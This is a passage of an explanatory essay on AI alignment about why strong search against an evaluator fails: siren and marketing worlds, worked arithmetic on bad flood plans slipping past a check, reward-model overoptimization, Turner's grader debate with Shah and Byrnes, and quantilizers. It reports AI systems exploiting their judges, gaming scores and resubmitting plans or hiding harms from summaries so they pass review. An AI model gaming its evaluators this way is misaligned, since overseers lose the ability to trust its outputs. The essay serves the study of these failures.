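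Siren worlds may be rare, since they need both the suffering and the means to hide it. Armstrong thinks **marketing worlds** are also a danger. These are designed to do as well as possible on inspection, even if that makes them worse in other ways, and they needn't hide any evil. He imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score on some measure of happiness. One looks after people who are happy and free to do as they like, while the other controls puppets that can appear to feel anything. The puppets will probably score higher, because happy people don't spend all their time showing that they are happy.

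Adding more checks doesn't remove the problem. If a world has to get past a summary, then an automated test and then a human inspector, the search will favour worlds that get past all three.

### Searching less

Armstrong's main remedy is to search less hard. A system could pick at random from all the worlds that people would call "really great". Siren and marketing worlds rank first because their scores are so high, but merely acceptable worlds far outnumber them, so a random choice will probably avoid them. A commenter suggested a simpler version, looking at worlds in random order and taking the first acceptable one.

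The system could also limit how many worlds it ranks. Suppose that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A search of 10^102 random worlds would find about 100 acceptable ones, with only a 1 in 10^18 chance of including a siren or marketing world. A search of 10^125 worlds would include about 100,000 siren or marketing worlds, and one of those would rank first.

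A more practical way to limit the search is to consider only the futures that could follow from real decisions. Armstrong imagines 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect the future of humanity, which give 2^25 possible futures, or about 33 million. He thinks a set this small is unlikely to include a marketing world, but likely to include an acceptable one because the decisions are important. The method fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that tries to do well on the inspection.

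Another commenter doubted that narrower searches help, because if we divide the possible worlds into small groups at random, each group will on average have the same proportion of bad worlds as the whole. Armstrong replied that a single siren world is enough to take first place when the system ranks worlds, whatever the proportion of bad ones, and that a small search will probably contain no siren worlds.

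The commenter also pointed out that the best-looking world needn't be worse than average. If looks and quality were unrelated among acceptable worlds, the best-looking one would be about as good as one chosen at random. Armstrong's conclusion follows only if looking better comes at the expense of being better. Another participant argued that this is likely among the best-looking worlds. Most worlds that look good are better than most that look bad, but once every remaining candidate looks excellent, the easiest way to make one look even better may be to exploit the inspectors' mistakes.

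The doubter suggested that a limited search might be safer because of where its candidates come from, rather than because it is small. If a "random" world means one that could plausibly come about, then people's values have already influenced the selection, because people try to bring about worlds they like.

### From one bad plan in 1,800 to almost every plan

Suppose a world model and a judgement model together check 100,000 flood plans that nobody has selected in any way, and 1% of the plans are bad. The check passes 5% of the bad plans and 90% of the good ones.

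| | Number of plans | Plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 50 |
| Good | 99,000 | 89,100 |

Only 50 of the 89,150 accepted plans, or about 0.06%, are bad. The check looks excellent, partly because few plans were bad to begin with.

Suppose one of those 50 bad plans gets a better predicted score than any good plan, while the other 49 get unremarkable scores. A planner draws plans at random from the same source and submits only the one with the best score. The chance that it submits a bad plan of this high-scoring kind is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n, where n is the number of plans it draws.

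| Plans considered | Chance that an accepted plan is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.9% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. Its 5% error rate applies to bad plans that weren't selected for their ability to pass, and the planner no longer submits those. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem, because a test on 10,000 random plans has only about a 10% chance of including one of the dangerous kind.

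A second check would help if it made different mistakes. If one in a hundred of the plans that fool the first check also fooled the second, a planner that considered 100,000 plans would submit one that fooled both about 1% of the time, instead of 63% with the first check alone. But a planner that considered 10 million plans would again submit a plan that passed wrongly 63% of the time. Each additional check increases the number of plans a planner can safely consider, as long as it makes different mistakes from the others.

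### When very large errors are not very rare

How quickly searching becomes dangerous depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose a plan's predicted score is its true quality plus an error, and quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After a long search, the planner finds a plan with a score of 10. The plan could be excellent, with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or ordinary, with a quality of 0 and an error of 10.

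Ordinary plans are about 270,000 times as common as plans with a quality of 5. But if errors follow the same bell curve as quality, an error of 5 is about 2 × 10^16 times as common as an error of 10. A high score is therefore much more likely to come from an excellent plan with an error of 5 than from an ordinary plan with an error of 10. On average, half of a high score reflects the plan's quality, so searching for higher scores keeps finding better plans.

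When errors are heavy-tailed, very large ones are much more common than on a bell curve. Suppose an error of 5 is only 16 times as likely as an error of 10. The ordinary plan is then about 17,000 times as likely as the excellent one (270,000 ÷ 16). Beyond a certain point, searching harder finds bigger errors, and the quality of the chosen plan falls back towards the average.

An average plan isn't a disaster, which fits the commenter's point about looks and quality. The plan the search finds is worse than average only if bad plans are especially prone to large errors, for example because the features that hide a harm also cause it.

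The share of people who dislike an outcome must be between 0 and 1, so no plan can get an enormous score from the judgement model. This limits the size of the errors, but many plans might tie for the best possible score. Alex Turner, who has written at length about AIs that search for high grades, expects that many of the plans at the top of a limited scale would not be good.

### Learned judges under pressure

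In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when an AI's answers are selected using a model trained to predict ratings. Asking people to rate every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large model's ratings in place of people's and trained smaller models to predict them. They then selected answers that a smaller model rated highly. As they selected more strongly, the smaller model's ratings kept rising, but the large model's ratings rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

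When they picked the best of n answers, the true improvement followed a simple curve:

d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n)

Here d measures how strong the selection is, and α and β depend on the judge. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true rating peaks when the system picks the best of about 150 answers. When it picks the best of about 24 million, all of the improvement is gone. Larger judges and those trained on more data generally withstood more selection.

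This is still a problem. In both the 2025 loan experiments by Farquhar and colleagues and the 2026 debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, AIs learned to exploit the models that judged them.

All of these experiments either selected answers that scored well or trained a model to produce them. None used a judge that predicts how a population would rate an outcome. The results are a good reason not to train a planner on predicted outcome judgements, but they don't show how long a check would keep working if the planner got no reward for passing it.

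### Two children who work hard

In many alignment proposals, one part of the system suggests plans and another part, the grader, scores them. Turner objects that if the first part is trying only to get a high score, it will look for any plan that gets one, including plans that the grader mistakenly scores too high.

He compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The value-child cares about working hard, while the evaluation-child cares about doing whatever his mother would *evaluate* as working hard. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans more highly when they involve him. The evaluation-child notices this and starts spending some of his work time near the gym teacher. As this child gets cleverer, he finds more and more flaws in his mother's judgement and eventually pursues plans that have nothing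 to do with school. The value-child has no reason to exploit these flaws, because doing so wouldn't get any work done.

Part of the trouble is the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated. If three plans are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 plans, it is too high by 3.2 standard deviations. Turner is worried about a system that considers every possible plan, including the ones its grader would misjudge most, not about someone who compares three research projects and picks the wrong one because they were in a bad mood.

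Turner thinks plans are not easier to evaluate than to produce when the planner knows how the grader works and designs plans to exploit it. The hope that evaluation is easier is common, and the reward-modelling proposal by Leike and colleagues relies on a version of it. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. He applies the same criticism to approval-directed agents whose actions can be as complicated as three paragraphs of English. He expects the problem to be mild if they have only a few simple actions to choose from.

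### Would an AI with its own values be safer?

Turner proposes instead to train an AI that cares directly about the thing people want, as the value-child does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that an AI could trick its grader but doubted that this alternative avoids the underlying problem. Training might produce an "almost-value-child" who values challenges that require hard work. He would sign up for increasingly hard courses, and his grades would fall. Similarly, if people mistakenly reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds, it may come to value the pictures. It will then use all its intelligence to pursue them, even though there is no grader to fool.

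Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. Someone who likes sweets would still like them after losing one of the many habits that make up this liking. A grader for every possible plan has to be far more reliable, because overrating a single terrible plan can cause a disaster. The value-child can also make mistakes, such as asking a friend to perform brain surgery on him to make him more hardworking. But he doesn't look for such mistakes, and a sensible person who values something tries to avoid being fooled about it.

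Shah wasn't convinced. He worried more about training aiming a value at the wrong thing than about a value with a piece missing. He also thought a grader's flaws would be acceptable as long as the AI couldn't find them. The grader might see all the reasoning behind a plan as well as the finished plan, and refuse any plan that would make the AI much smarter without improving the grader too. In his view, people need good ways of judging an AI's behaviour whichever design they choose, because instilling the right values requires them too.

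Steven Byrnes thought Turner was really criticizing simple graders that never change, ignore warning signs such as a plan seeming "sketchy", and must judge an enormous range of plans. He also argued that giving the AI its own values hides the conflict without removing it. If the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the AI may find a plan that it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds but the programmer considers a loophole.

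After they talked further, Turner blamed his own unclear writing for the apparent disagreement. He objects to systems where the grader's output is the main or only thing the planner is trying to increase, not to every system that contains a grader. For example, he is fine with an agent that thinks of five plans for a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun.

Turner has a good argument against rewarding a planner for high grades, but Shah is also right about training. Someone still has to check whether the AI has the intended values, and an AI with slightly wrong values might propose plans that only an outside check would stop.

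### A planner that doesn't care about the check

The five-step procedure needn't involve this kind of planner, as Turner defines it. Suppose the planner wants to reduce flood damage and a separate check rejects some of its plans. Once a plan has passed, the planner gains nothing from a better predicted judgement. With a threshold of 0.5, it therefore has no reason to look for a plan that only 1% of people are predicted to dislike. If it proposes plans in random order and the town takes the first that passes, 0.06% of accepted plans are bad, no matter how many it has to propose.

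A planner that only tries to minimize cost can still end up favoring bad plans that pass the check. Say it considers 10,000 plans and picks the cheapest one that passes. About 100 are bad, and five of those pass, along with 8,910 good ones. If cost is unrelated to whether a plan is bad, the cheapest plan that passes will be bad only 0.06% of the time. But what makes a plan bad often also makes it cheap, for example when a contractor saves money on the wall's foundations. If the five bad plans that pass are cheaper than all the good ones, the planner will choose a bad plan every time.

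Allowing repeated attempts also makes a bad plan more likely to pass. If the planner submits 20 slightly different versions of a bad plan, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Telling the planner why a plan failed makes this harder to control. If the planner learns that the farmers upstream would object, it could compensate them, or it could find a version of the plan whose summary doesn't mention them. The town could limit the number of attempts and have people review any plan that passes after several failures.

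The pressure to fool the judge is greatest if developers train the planner on the verdicts, because the planner can then learn to produce whatever gets a yes. A planner that is trying to get a bad plan through can also beat a threshold more easily than a ranking. In the example, one bad plan in 20 passes the check, but only one in 1,000 outscores every good plan. Using the check only to reject plans is therefore safer mainly because it gives the planner less reason to fool the judge, and this advantage disappears if the planner is rewarded for passing.

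### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor proposed the **quantilizer**, a way to search for good plans while limiting the damage from errors. It takes plans from a trusted source, such as the ones human engineers would propose, and ranks them by predicted value. It then picks at random from the top share, q, which is the top 10% when q = 0.1.

The limit on damage comes from simple arithmetic. Keeping only the top 10% of plans makes each of them at most ten times as likely as before. If the trusted source's plans cause some average amount of harm that the score leaves out, the quantilizer's plans can cause at most ten times as much on average. In general,

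expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected harm from the trusted source

If the plans of a town's engineers cause an average of $10,000 of unnoticed damage, the town's expected damage is at most $100,000 with q = 0.1 and at most $1 million with q = 0.01. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, no other strategy that limits costs in this way does better.

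In the earlier example, 50 of the 100,000 plans were bad but passed the check. A planner that took the highest-scoring plan would choose a bad one. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses from 10,000 plans, so even if all 50 were among them, the chance of picking one would be 0.5%. With q = 0.01, it could be as high as 5%.

Picking at random from *all* the plans above some standard doesn't give this protection if the plans come from an untrusted source, because one plan that meets the standard is to build a second AI that maximises the score. A quantilizer would probably avoid such plans if its trusted source rarely produces them.

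A quantilizer depends on a trusted distribution of plans, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where that distribution would come from and how anybody would estimate its expected harm or decide how much risk to accept. If no engineer has ever proposed a good solution, a quantilizer can't find one either. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated choices. With q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten choices can become up to 10^10 times as likely as it would be under the trusted distribution, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. A quantilizer can avoid this by choosing a whole flood plan at once instead of choosing the wall's route, height and materials separately.

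The guarantee also depends on whether the score overrates or underrates plans. Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer offers the best guarantee if the score can overrate a plan by any amount but can underrate it only up to some limit. If the score can underrate a plan by any amount but can overrate it only up to some limit, either copying the trusted source or maximising the score gives a better guarantee. If both kinds of error can be arbitrarily large, only copying offers any guarantee.

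Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games where the AI's score differed from the true goal. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring games played by humans. In one game, a car had to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. An agent trained to maximise the score stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.

| Game | Quantilizers against maximising the score | Quantilizers against copying all the human games |
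|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | better | somewhat worse |
| Hopper | better | much better with q = 0.01, little different with larger q |
| Video Pinball | better | somewhat worse |

The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, but quantilizers did best in Hopper. These results support not maximizing the score, but they are weak evidence that quantilizers improve on imitating people. The scores were also fixed formulas, so the tests don't show how well a quantilizer would perform when a learned judgement model makes errors.

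A town might also have too few plans to choose from. If its engineers have drawn up 50 over the years, the top 10% is five plans, which the council could read itself. To get thousands, the town would need a model that imitates the engineers, and the guarantee would then depend on how rarely that model produces a terrible plan that no engineer would have suggested.
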